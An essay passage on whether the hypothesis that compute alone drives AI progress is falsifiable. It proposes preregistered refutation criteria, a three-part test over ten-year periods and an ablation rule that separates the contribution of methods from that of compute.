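Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, find a similar problem in the belief that larger models will keep gaining abilities. Their weak version of this belief is that loss falls as a power law in compute, which would be false if the curve went flat. Their strong version is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls, and they consider it unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. Pachocki's forecast shares part of this weakness, since he names a range of loss at which he expects transformative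 abilities but doesn't know what they will be.

Sutton treats his own lesson as open to evidence. He told Patel that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not apply to the next 70 years. To test the only-driver claim in the same spirit, somebody would have to choose the fields and the measures of performance before looking at the results. The periods should be long, perhaps ten years each, because compute then grows about 32-fold even at the traditional pace of Moore's law. The claim would have three parts:

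| Part of the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| When the leading systems in a field use at least ten times as much compute, they get clearly better. | A decade in which compute grew tenfold or more and performance hardly changed |
| They don't get clearly better while their compute stays about the same. | A decade of clear improvement on roughly constant compute |
| No other input passes the same two tests. | Another input, such as better methods, that passes both in every field and decade |

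"Clearly better" must also be defined in advance, for example as half as many errors or 200 more Elo points. The third part is necessary because of the word "only". If methods also improved whenever performance did, compute would be one consistent driver among several.

The test needs a rule for classifying ideas that make more compute useful. One option is to swap old and new parts, as Fichte and colleagues did with SAT solvers. Any improvement from using the new method with the old amount of compute counts as the method's contribution. Any improvement from using the old method with the new amount counts as compute's contribution. The remaining improvement required both, so it can't be credited to either alone. Under this rule, Monte Carlo tree search counts as an idea even though it also helped Go programs benefit from faster machines.

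Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they run an experiment. Somebody could do that now for a study of the next decade, and store the programs, training data and tests of 2026. In 2036, researchers would train the 2026 designs with 2036 amounts of compute and the 2036 designs with 2026 amounts, then compare both with the best systems of 2036.
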